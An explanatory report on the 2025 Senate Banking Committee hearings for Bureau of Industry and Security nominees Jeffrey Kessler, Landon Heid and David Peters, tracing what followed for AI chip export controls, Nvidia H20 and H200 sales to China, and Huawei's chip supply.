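# The Senate Banking Committee's 2025 hearings on Jeffrey Kessler and the other export control nominees

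## Who were the nominees, and how did the Senate decide on them?

In 2025 the Senate Banking Committee held hearings on three people President Donald Trump had nominated to run the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on "dual-use" exports, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and issues licenses for them. These controls cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler as head of the bureau in March 2025 and David Peters as its enforcement chief in October. The committee approved Landon Heid, Trump's choice to oversee the export rules, in May, but Trump withdrew the nomination in September before the full Senate voted.

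### The bureau and its tools

Export controls are the best-known part of BIS's work. The bureau also handles tariffs justified on national security grounds, surveys US companies to find weak points in defense supply chains, and runs a program on risky foreign communications technology. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called this "a sizable toolkit" in a letter to Kessler that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. Warren is the committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

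The Senate's standing rules give the Banking Committee responsibility for export controls, including those on chips, as well as for banks and housing, so a nominee to BIS goes there first.

BIS gets its power to control exports from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018 with votes from both parties. The act also gives Congress some powers. For example, the committee's chairman or ranking member can ask BIS for information about the licenses it handles.

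An export license is the bureau's permission for a sale that its rules would otherwise forbid. In Trump's first term, BIS licensed the sale of jet engines for a new Chinese airliner, a decision Warren condemned in her letter. The Entity List names foreign organizations that cannot receive specified US goods or technology without a license. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is on the list, so an American firm must apply to BIS before selling it a controlled component. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. Under this rule, a Taiwanese chipmaker that uses American machines can need a US license to supply Huawei, even if the chips never pass through the United States.

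Three posts at BIS require Senate confirmation. The under secretary runs the bureau. The assistant secretary for export administration oversees the rules and licensing. Karen Freifeld of Reuters described the job as helping to design the controls that keep AI chips, and the equipment to make them, from China. The assistant secretary for export enforcement pursues people who break the rules. Peters (2026), by then in office, told a House subcommittee that the job covers both civil and criminal cases. Enforcement agents investigate violations, while export control officers abroad watch for diversion (goods going to a forbidden user) and transshipment (goods going there through a third country).

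### Early 2025

Kessler's nomination reached the Senate on February 3, 2025. The Biden administration had just issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide license requirements for advanced AI chips on terms that varied by country, and the Trump administration had to decide what to do with it. On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump had also ordered a review of export controls aimed at closing loopholes, in a memorandum titled "America First Trade Policy".

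That same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American reasoning models then on the market. Some took R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed, while others, including Warren, thought the controls needed to be tighter. She wrote to Kessler that "in light of DeepSeek" the government should crack down on chip smuggling and strengthen its controls on chipmaking equipment. She also welcomed Trump's review of loopholes and hoped BIS would use its own review of the AI Diffusion Rule to strengthen the rule.

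On paper, the ranking member and the White House were asking for much the same thing, but the votes split almost entirely along party lines.

### Three careers

In Trump's first term, Kessler, a trade lawyer, was the assistant secretary of commerce for enforcement and compliance, a post concerned with unfair trade and tariffs. The Senate confirmed him for it unanimously. He then returned to private practice and was a partner at the law firm WilmerHale when Trump nominated him. In *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler* (2025), he told the committee that his clients there had sought his advice on trade and investment rules, including how to reduce their exposure to China. He said that BIS "must do much more" to protect critical technologies. He also asked for a "balanced approach" that would spare American companies overly complex rules, but he did not say how he would choose when the two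 aims conflicted.

Heid had spent his career on China. He was a US diplomat for five years, including time at the embassy in Beijing during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and then joined the staff of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Freifeld called him a "China hawk" who had helped set the committee's technology policy. In January 2025, the month before his nomination, the committee supported a strong global licensing system for AI technology. In *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid* (2025), he told senators that China's pursuit of AI and advanced semiconductors was a "profound threat" to US security. He presented export controls as a bipartisan tradition, citing Trump's first-term controls on Huawei and the Biden administration's later controls on advanced chip technology.

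Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Taps Nominee to Oversee BIS Export Enforcement* (2025) reported that the White House sent Peters's nomination to Congress on April 29 without a biography. He provided one at his hearing, in *Prepared Statement of David Peters* (2025). He finished law school at William & Mary in 2008, served eight years in the Marine Corps and saw combat in Helmand Province, Afghanistan. He then became a federal prosecutor, first in the Eastern District of Virginia and later in the Justice Department's Fraud Section. His cases ranged from complex fraud to Mexican and Colombian criminal organizations. Some were directly relevant to the new job because he had used ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an older law that is also the basis for most US sanctions, to investigate and prosecute people for illegally exporting sensitive technology. He was the only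 one of the three nominees whose prepared statement described bringing criminal export cases.

### From hearing to vote

A nominee to BIS testifies before the committee and answers written questions from its members. The committee then votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate, which makes the final decision. The committee considered three such nominations in 2025.

| Nominee | Post | Hearing | Written answers | Committee vote | Outcome |
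|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler | Under secretary | February 27 | Early March | 13–11, March 6 | Senate confirmed him 54–45, March 13 |
| Landon Heid | Export administration | April 10 | Public on May 5 | 13–11, May 6 | Trump withdrew the nomination, September 10 |
| David Peters | Export enforcement | June 12 | July | 13–11, July 23 | Senate confirmed him in a 51–47 group vote, October 7 |

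Warren's letter to Kessler, dated February 26, is the fullest statement of what the Democrats wanted from BIS. The eight-page letter ends with 22 numbered questions, many with several parts. She asked him to come to the hearing the next day ready to answer them, and to send written answers before the committee voted. Some were broad, such as when the country should use export controls. In others, she sought firm promises. She asked whether he would report to the committee within 180 days on the tools and resources BIS needed, whether he would refuse pay from any company that BIS regulates for at least four years after leaving, and whether he would ever take a company off the Entity List because Xi Jinping, China's president, had asked for it.

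The last question reflected her main worry, which was more about Trump than Kessler. She argued that in his first term Trump had given up important controls to make deals with Xi, and she urged Kessler to resist if it happened again. Her one complaint about Kessler's own record concerned the process for exempting companies from steel and aluminum tariffs. The Commerce Department's inspector general had found that process "neither transparent nor objective", and Warren called Kessler "integral" to it. Her criticism is weakened by the fact that the finding came from a review of 2018, and Kessler joined the department in 2019. But the inspector general reported in 2021 that the process still lacked transparency.

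Kessler had promised a series of reviews, including one on whether BIS needed more legal authority, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS*. On March 6 the committee voted on him and three nominees to other agencies. Warren opposed all four, partly because each had "failed to provide meaningful responses" to her questions, according to Roll Call's *Senate Banking backs McKernan’s nomination for CFPB director* (2025). Two other Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks, supported William Pulte for a housing finance post but not Kessler.

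A week later the full Senate confirmed Kessler, less than six weeks after receiving his nomination. According to the Congressional Record's *Vote on Kessler Nomination* (2025), Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was the only senator to cross party lines, joining all 53 Republicans in voting yes. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, was absent.

Warren criticized Heid for refusing to rule out lifting the export controls aimed at Russia's war machine, Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*. But his written answers on China were close to her own position. He wrote that the United States had been "too slow" to respond to new technology and to its adversaries' illegal buying, and that BIS should update its controls often. The committee still divided 13–11 on his nomination.

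In his *Opening Statement* (2025) at that session, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, described confirming nominees as one of the committee's most important jobs and said it had to keep moving quickly to get qualified people into the government. That argument would have applied to almost any nominee. He made a case more specific to BIS a year later, for a different candidate.

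Peters drew the harshest criticism, with Warren calling him "woefully unprepared for this role". At the hearing, she had asked him whether the United States should impose "robust safeguards" to keep chips sold under Trump's new AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from ending up in China. Peters replied, both at the hearing and later in writing, that such safeguards were a matter for export administration, not enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement*.

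Peters described the bureau's structure correctly, since the people who write rules and grant licenses set the conditions on a chip sale. But Warren also had a point when she told him in her written questions, which the committee published as *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025), that stopping diversion would be at the core of the enforcement job. A prosecutor can reasonably have a view on which safeguards would make his cases easier to bring. Referring the question to export administration also had no practical effect, because the Senate had not confirmed anyone to run it.

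The Senate confirmed Peters on October 7 in a single vote on more than 100 nominees, including ambassadors, federal prosecutors and members of regulatory commissions, so the result shows almost nothing about what senators thought of him. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025) shows that nobody crossed party lines and that the only two absentees were Republicans. Slotkin, who had supported Kessler, voted no with the other Democrats. One opponent of the group procedure placed a list in that day's Congressional Record (2025) of nominees they would have backed in separate votes, so voting against the group did not always mean opposing a particular nominee. Kessler's 54–45 vote is a better guide to opinion because he was the only one of the three to get a separate floor vote.

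Warren said she opposed each of the three nominees for refusing to make a commitment or answer a question. None of them had asked for weaker controls on China, and Heid had asked for tougher ones.

### Why Trump withdrew Heid

After the committee vote in May, Heid's nomination sat on the Senate's calendar for four months. Trump withdrew it on September 10. He gave no public reason, and neither the White House nor Heid responded when Freifeld asked for comment. At the time, Heid was working for the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy.

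Chris McGuire, a technology and national security expert who had worked at the State Department until that summer, called the withdrawal "very concerning". He wrote on X that he hoped it did not mean the administration would further weaken limits on selling advanced technology to China, but added, "I fear that it does".

The circumstances lend his reading some support. Heid's former committee had backed the global chip restrictions that the administration was planning to rescind. In July, the administration had also reversed its April decision to restrict sales to China of the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for that market. A known hawk in charge of writing the rules might have made it awkward to loosen them.

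It is also hard to blame the Senate for Heid's failed nomination. Republicans held 53 seats and could have confirmed Heid without any Democratic votes. David Fogel, a nominee for another Commerce post, testified at the same April hearing as Heid, and the Senate confirmed him in the October group vote along with Peters. Heid could probably have been confirmed the same way if Trump had left the nomination in place.

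None of this shows why the nomination was withdrawn. McGuire expressed a fear and did not claim inside knowledge. Heid had praised Trump's trade policy at his hearing and was still on the president's staff when the withdrawal came, which makes a complete break over China less likely. A personal reason or a quarrel over staffing could also have gone unexplained. The withdrawal left the job of writing the export rules to an interim official, Steven Haines, Export Compliance Daily reported.

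### A second nominee for the same post

Trump later nominated Abby Warren for the post that Heid had not taken up, and she testified on July 23, 2026. *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026) describes a career in all three branches of the federal government, with jobs in the Senate and the federal courts before her current one as the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology. Her statement refers to "adversaries" and "strategic competitors" but never mentions China, whereas Heid's had named China or its Communist Party in nearly every paragraph.

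Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who introduced her, said that the country was in a race with China over AI and that the right leaders would give it an advantage. This time Scott spoke about the importance of the post itself, saying that its decisions would help keep sensitive technology from adversaries and decide whether the United States won the AI race.

*Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (IANS, 2026) reports that Democrats asked Abby Warren about particular cases. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada worried that looser limits on advanced semiconductors would speed up China's AI development. Warren answered that "as an attorney" she would go back to the statute, ECRA, and that she understood strong controls to be in place, though they had to keep up with the technology. Jack Reed of Rhode Island raised reports that Chinese-owned companies had imported advanced Nvidia and AMD chips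 through a loophole before the government closed it. Warren said she was "not aware of any such loophole" but promised to review the rules. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland cited reports that career officials were worried about links between China and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Warren said she was not aware of any specific concerns and that she valued the expertise of the bureau's career staff.

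These were careful answers, and from someone who already worked on AI law at the department they were also rather thin.

The Senate confirmed dozens of nominees in another group vote on August 7, 2026, but Abby Warren does not appear in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). By then, the administration had gone about a year and a half without a Senate-confirmed official in charge of the export rules. Brian Johnson, a nominee to lead the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had testified at the same hearing as Warren. The committee advanced him on a party-line vote on September 17, as Williams (2026) reported in *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*. It is unclear whether the Senate had voted on Warren by December 2026.

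## What did the nominees say about AI chip exports, and what followed?

The AI Diffusion Rule was already law when Kessler and Heid came before the committee, but companies did not yet have to comply with it. The Biden administration had published it on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office, and set a May 15 deadline for complying with most of it. Kessler had doubts about the rule, and BIS dropped it two months after he was confirmed. BIS later approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, then in November 2026 restricted those companies' access to chips in foreign data centers.

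### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The United States already required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended that requirement to the whole world, with terms that varied by destination.

| Destinations | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Companies based there generally needed no license if they certified that they would follow security conditions |
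| China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo | BIS would presume that it should refuse a license, as before |
| Everywhere else, including Israel, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | BIS would presume approval until a country reached its limit for 2025–2027, then refuse |

The limit for each country in the last row was 790 million "total processing performance" (TPP), a score based on how many calculations a chip can do per second and how precise they are. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the limit was equal to about 50,000 H200s.

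One exception let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license. BIS could also double a country's limit if its government gave security assurances. A data center operator that passed a security review could also get its own allowance in each country, rising to about 5 billion TPP in 2027. BIS chose those allowances to keep approved operators about 12 months behind the clusters of chips needed to train the most advanced models.

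Companies based in the United States or a partner country could also apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. Approved companies could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country. The rule's "50 percent" condition applied only to American companies with this approval, which had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

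The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It would refuse licenses by default for exports outside the partner countries, with an exception for companies based in partner countries. It reasoned that even one leak could be disastrous because thieves can copy weights endlessly. Open models were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best open one.

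### What senators wanted and how the nominees answered

In a letter to Kessler published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren called for keeping the worldwide license requirement and a licensing policy that kept the most advanced training capacity in the United States. She also wanted to restrict "powerful inference chips like the H20". The H20 was better suited to inference, which means running a trained model, than to training.

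Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Heid that he agreed with the rule's goals but considered it "misguided" and rushed. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List*, Ricketts objected to "arbitrary purchase limits" and cumbersome licensing for about 150 countries, including allies such as Israel. He feared those countries would buy cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology beyond the reach of US controls.

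He was right that the rule treated some close allies as second-tier customers. But small orders were exempt, so the limits mainly affected large data centers, and Huawei was making too few chips in 2025 to supply many of those abroad. The risk he described was more serious in the long run, if the limits gave other countries a lasting reason to avoid relying on American suppliers.

Kessler's position was closer to Ricketts's than to Warren's. In written answers published by the Senate Banking Committee, he supported using export controls to keep the most advanced AI technology from adversaries, "wherever located". But he repeated the concerns about the rule that he had raised at his hearing, and said he would consider "more effective, less burdensome ways to address the problem".

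Heid did not mention the rule when Warren asked him the same question. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (2025), he wrote that China was seeking American AI technology through smuggling and "third-country carve outs", and that export rules had to address this. At his hearing, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had worried that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

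Warren asked both men to keep a requirement that US companies hold 50 percent of their computing infrastructure in the United States, though her description made the requirement sound broader than it was. Neither agreed to keep it. Kessler favored policies that "incentivize" companies to build at home and promised to review the controls. Heid replied that Trump was committed to strong domestic computing capacity.

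They were much more direct about Xi Jinping. Both answered "No" to Warren's question about taking companies off the Entity List or relaxing controls on technologies like semiconductors at Xi's "behest". In her letter to Kessler, Warren explained that she asked because Trump had restored the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE's access to American technology in 2018 after Xi requested it, even though ZTE had extensively violated US sanctions.

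### How BIS dropped the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. The agency called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the change would help keep the United States ahead in AI. According to Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company, BIS also argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The same day, BIS issued three guidance documents that focused more narrowly on China.

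That addressed the "less burdensome" part of Kessler's answer, but the administration was slow to produce a replacement. In late February 2026, it sent a draft to other agencies for review. The draft tied licensing to the amount of computing power a buyer planned to install, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft then disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

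The old rule was still in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Warren wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, on November 19, 2025. She asked whether BIS should have sent the May 2025 announcement to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which gives lawmakers a fast way to overturn new agency rules.

The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule and was using its discretion over enforcement in the meantime. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) agreed that the planned rescission was not final, and found no sign that the department had taken any of the steps needed to complete it. But GAO concluded that refusing to enforce the rule against anyone was a final decision, and that BIS had to submit it to Congress.

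Warren put GAO's decision in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. The decision was a procedural victory. GAO did not rule on whether dropping the AI Diffusion Rule was good policy, and it did not tell BIS to start enforcing the rule.

The long delay also left companies unsure which requirements still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to one of its offices outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement dated from 2023 and had never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule.

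BIS finally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, including the controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025, the month after Kessler's confirmation, the administration restricted sales of the H20 to China, as Warren had asked. It reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the reversal to a trade deal involving Chinese rare-earth magnets.

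In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the US government taking a 25 percent share. The following month, BIS changed its rules to consider applications to export chips up to roughly the level of the H200 or AMD's MI325X on their merits, instead of presuming that it should refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that the change was needed to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

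According to the Federal Register text, the new policy capped a company's shipments of a chip to China at half of what it shipped to customers for use in the United States. Production for China could not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The plan alarmed members of Congress from both parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, as reported in The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

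Pottinger's objection is hard to answer with a volume limit. A cap tied to American sales means China receives fewer new H200s than the United States, but the cap rises with those sales and does little to control what the Chinese military learns from the companies that buy the chips.

For months, few if any H200s reached China. On February 24, 2026, Peters told the same House committee that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On July 14, Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Two days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, responded in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that even small sales were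 a serious risk. It noted that Kessler had not disclosed how many chips had been exported and had left open the possibility of more exports.

In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after they got their licenses. The approvals came within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

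None of this disproves Kessler's account, because a license allows a sale but does not require it, and it was unclear how many of the approved chips had reached China. But "minimal exports" described what had arrived, and the licenses better show what BIS was willing to allow. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's ranking member, said in December that lawmakers would have more questions in 2027 about H20 and H200 sales, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

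### Did anyone relax controls at Xi's request?

These decisions relaxed semiconductor controls, which Warren had asked about, but they do not show that Kessler or anyone else acted at Xi's request. According to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*, Trump said that Xi "responded positively" to the H200 plan, which describes a reaction to an offer. The administration also had its own reasons to allow the sales, including the government's 25 percent share and Lutnick's argument about dependence. China was also not especially eager to buy the chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

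Xi could still have asked for looser controls in private. Warren's broader fear that Trump would trade controls away for short-term deals seems better founded than the concern behind her narrow question to the nominees. Lutnick described the H20 reversal as part of a bargain with China, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after Trump and Xi met that autumn. Kessler could keep his word about Xi and still carry out a bargain Trump had made. Trump withdrew Heid's nomination in September, so Heid never held the post to which his answer applied.

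### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. In 2009, BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

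The AI Diffusion Rule would have closed part of this gap. It required buyers in partner countries who used its license exemption to certify that they would not rent companies based outside those countries enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models. BIS gave up that protection when it stopped enforcing the rule.

Warren had also asked both nominees whether a Chinese company that could not import a piece of American software should be able to log into a computer in the United States and use it there. Kessler said he would review BIS's work on remote access and consider whether to do more. Heid was firmer, promising to work to ensure that China could not get advanced AI technology "either through direct imports or remotely".

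BIS issued an interim final rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, before the public had commented on it. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (equivalent to about 760 H200s) to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

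Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Malaysia and Singapore were the two countries Banks had named at Heid's hearing. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

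US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips.

It is unclear how much of the rule was Kessler's work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that the bureau had not written.

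## What did they say about Huawei and front companies, and what followed?

At Kessler's hearing on February 27, 2025, a senator asked him about a report that Huawei had obtained hundreds of thousands of chips that US rules should have kept from it. He called this "a huge concern". BIS later penalized two companies for illegally supplying Huawei and China's leading chipmaker. In September 2025 it also adopted an ownership rule like one Heid had proposed, but suspended it six weeks later. The suspension was still in force in December 2026.

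### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it needs a US license to make chips for Huawei. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But in October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI processor mass-produced by a Chinese company, and found a TSMC chip inside.

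That chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not on the Entity List at the time. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) suggests a route with three steps:

1. Sophgo gave TSMC a design and ordered chips. Checking Sophgo's name against the Entity List would have turned up nothing.
2. TSMC made the chips and shipped them to Sophgo.
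3. The chips reached Huawei, which built them into processors sold under its own name.

The last step is the least certain, because Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

Besides checking names, TSMC could have spotted the problem from the chip's design. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said the design was meant for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for any company based in China. He estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million matching chips, far more than the number raised at Kessler's hearing.

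The Biden administration acted before Kessler testified, but left him to decide whether anyone should be punished. In November 2024, it ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers certain advanced chips that could be used for AI. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which required foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they complete certain checks.

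### Who paid a penalty?

Freifeld reported that Kessler told senators BIS should use "the full scope of enforcement and penalty authorities that it has". He was more guarded in his written answers, which the committee published. Warren asked whether Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, had broken US law by using American technology to make advanced 7-nanometer chips, and whether he would revoke any licenses they still had. Kessler said he would "refrain from prejudging" any company, but promised to review the case and consider what to do about existing licenses.

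That was a fair answer from someone who might soon have to decide the case, but it committed him only to a review. It is unclear whether BIS revoked any licenses as a result. In answers that the Senate Banking Committee also published, Heid wrote that the country could not let Huawei use American technology to make gains that harmed national security, but he did not say how he would prevent this.

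In April 2025, people familiar with the TSMC investigation told Reuters that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the illegal sales. BIS had taken no public action by then. In a December letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but the only evidence he cited was the April report about a possible fine. Warren cited the same report when she described the case in July 2026 and did not mention an actual penalty, so BIS had probably not announced one by then.

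BIS did penalize other suppliers. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a California company that makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, which BIS (2026) called its second-highest penalty ever. According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), this was the legal maximum for the 56 shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million. In June, BIS (2026) announced that the German company Bosch had agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei sensors and software without a license. The penalty was half the value of the goods, and Bosch had reported itself and cooperated.

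These penalties are consistent with Kessler's written promise that BIS would consider the maximum "in appropriate cases". But neither case involved AI chips, and both penalties were for the supplier rather than the Chinese buyer.

### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

Lim (2025) reported that in May 2025 the United States warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export controls. It alleged that Huawei had relied on American processes and equipment to design and produce the chips. US rules forbid knowingly using a controlled item that was supplied illegally, so a company could break them by using Ascend chips even outside the United States. The warning came close to the judgment about Huawei that Kessler had declined to make two months earlier.

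On June 12, Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei would be able to make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of them to stay in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the same figure and his warning that China was "catching up quickly".

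Outside analysts gave much higher estimates. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend processors that year and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". The research group Epoch AI later estimated 2025 production at 800,000.

The difference may partly reflect what each side counted. The analysts included processors built around dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's output would have been much lower without that stockpile. Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could make. If so, he left out the chips from the violation he had called a huge concern. But the analysts also thought SMIC could make far more dies than his figure implied, so this probably does not explain the whole difference.

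Estimates for 2026 are harder to compare because they use different units. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, David Feith cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The estimate measured Huawei's output as the number of Nvidia B300 chips that would provide the same computing power. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported Huawei's own plans, which counted dies.

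| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend processors, including those with TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascend processors |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend processors, including those with stockpiled or smuggled memory |
| Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including Huawei's inventory |
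| Feith | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 | Computing power, in B300 equivalents |

Huawei's newer processors contain two dies each, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for about 800,000 processors. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's 1.5 million processors would have the computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a B300 is about 3.4 times as powerful as an H100, so Huawei's output would equal about 260,000 B300s. That is well above the top of Feith's range, but both agree that Huawei is far behind. Epoch AI put Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Feith put it at 1 to 2 percent of US production.

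Moolenaar's letter cited a report that the White House had considered forecasts of "a few million" Ascend 910C processors in 2026 when it decided to allow H200 sales to China. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make only about 430,000 of that model.

The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Warren asked both nominees whether they would consider putting CXMT, China's largest memory maker, on the Entity List. Kessler again declined to prejudge the decision. Heid said any Chinese firm seeking advanced American technology should face "intense scrutiny". CXMT was still not on the list in September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI thought CXMT's memory could go into hundreds of thousands of Huawei's Ascend processors in 2026.

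### The Malaysian subsidiary

A company on the Entity List may be able to order through a subsidiary it owns openly, rather than a secret front company, because a listing does not automatically cover subsidiaries.

Suppose a listed Chinese company owns all of a Malaysian firm that is not on the list. The Malaysian firm orders American chips that normally need no license for Malaysia.

- **Without an ownership rule:** The seller checks the Malaysian firm's name, does not find it on the list and can ship the chips. The sale would be illegal if the seller knew that the chips were going on to the parent.
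- **With a 50 percent rule:** The seller also has to check who owns the firm. Because a listed company owns at least half of it, the seller needs the same license as it would to supply the parent.

Heid proposed such a rule at his April hearing, when Banks asked about DeepSeek's access to Nvidia chips through third countries. He said companies could tell the Commerce Department, "That's my Malaysian entity. You didn't put it on the Entity List". The Treasury Department already applied a 50 percent rule to its sanctions, and Heid called copying it "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly", Export Compliance Daily reported.

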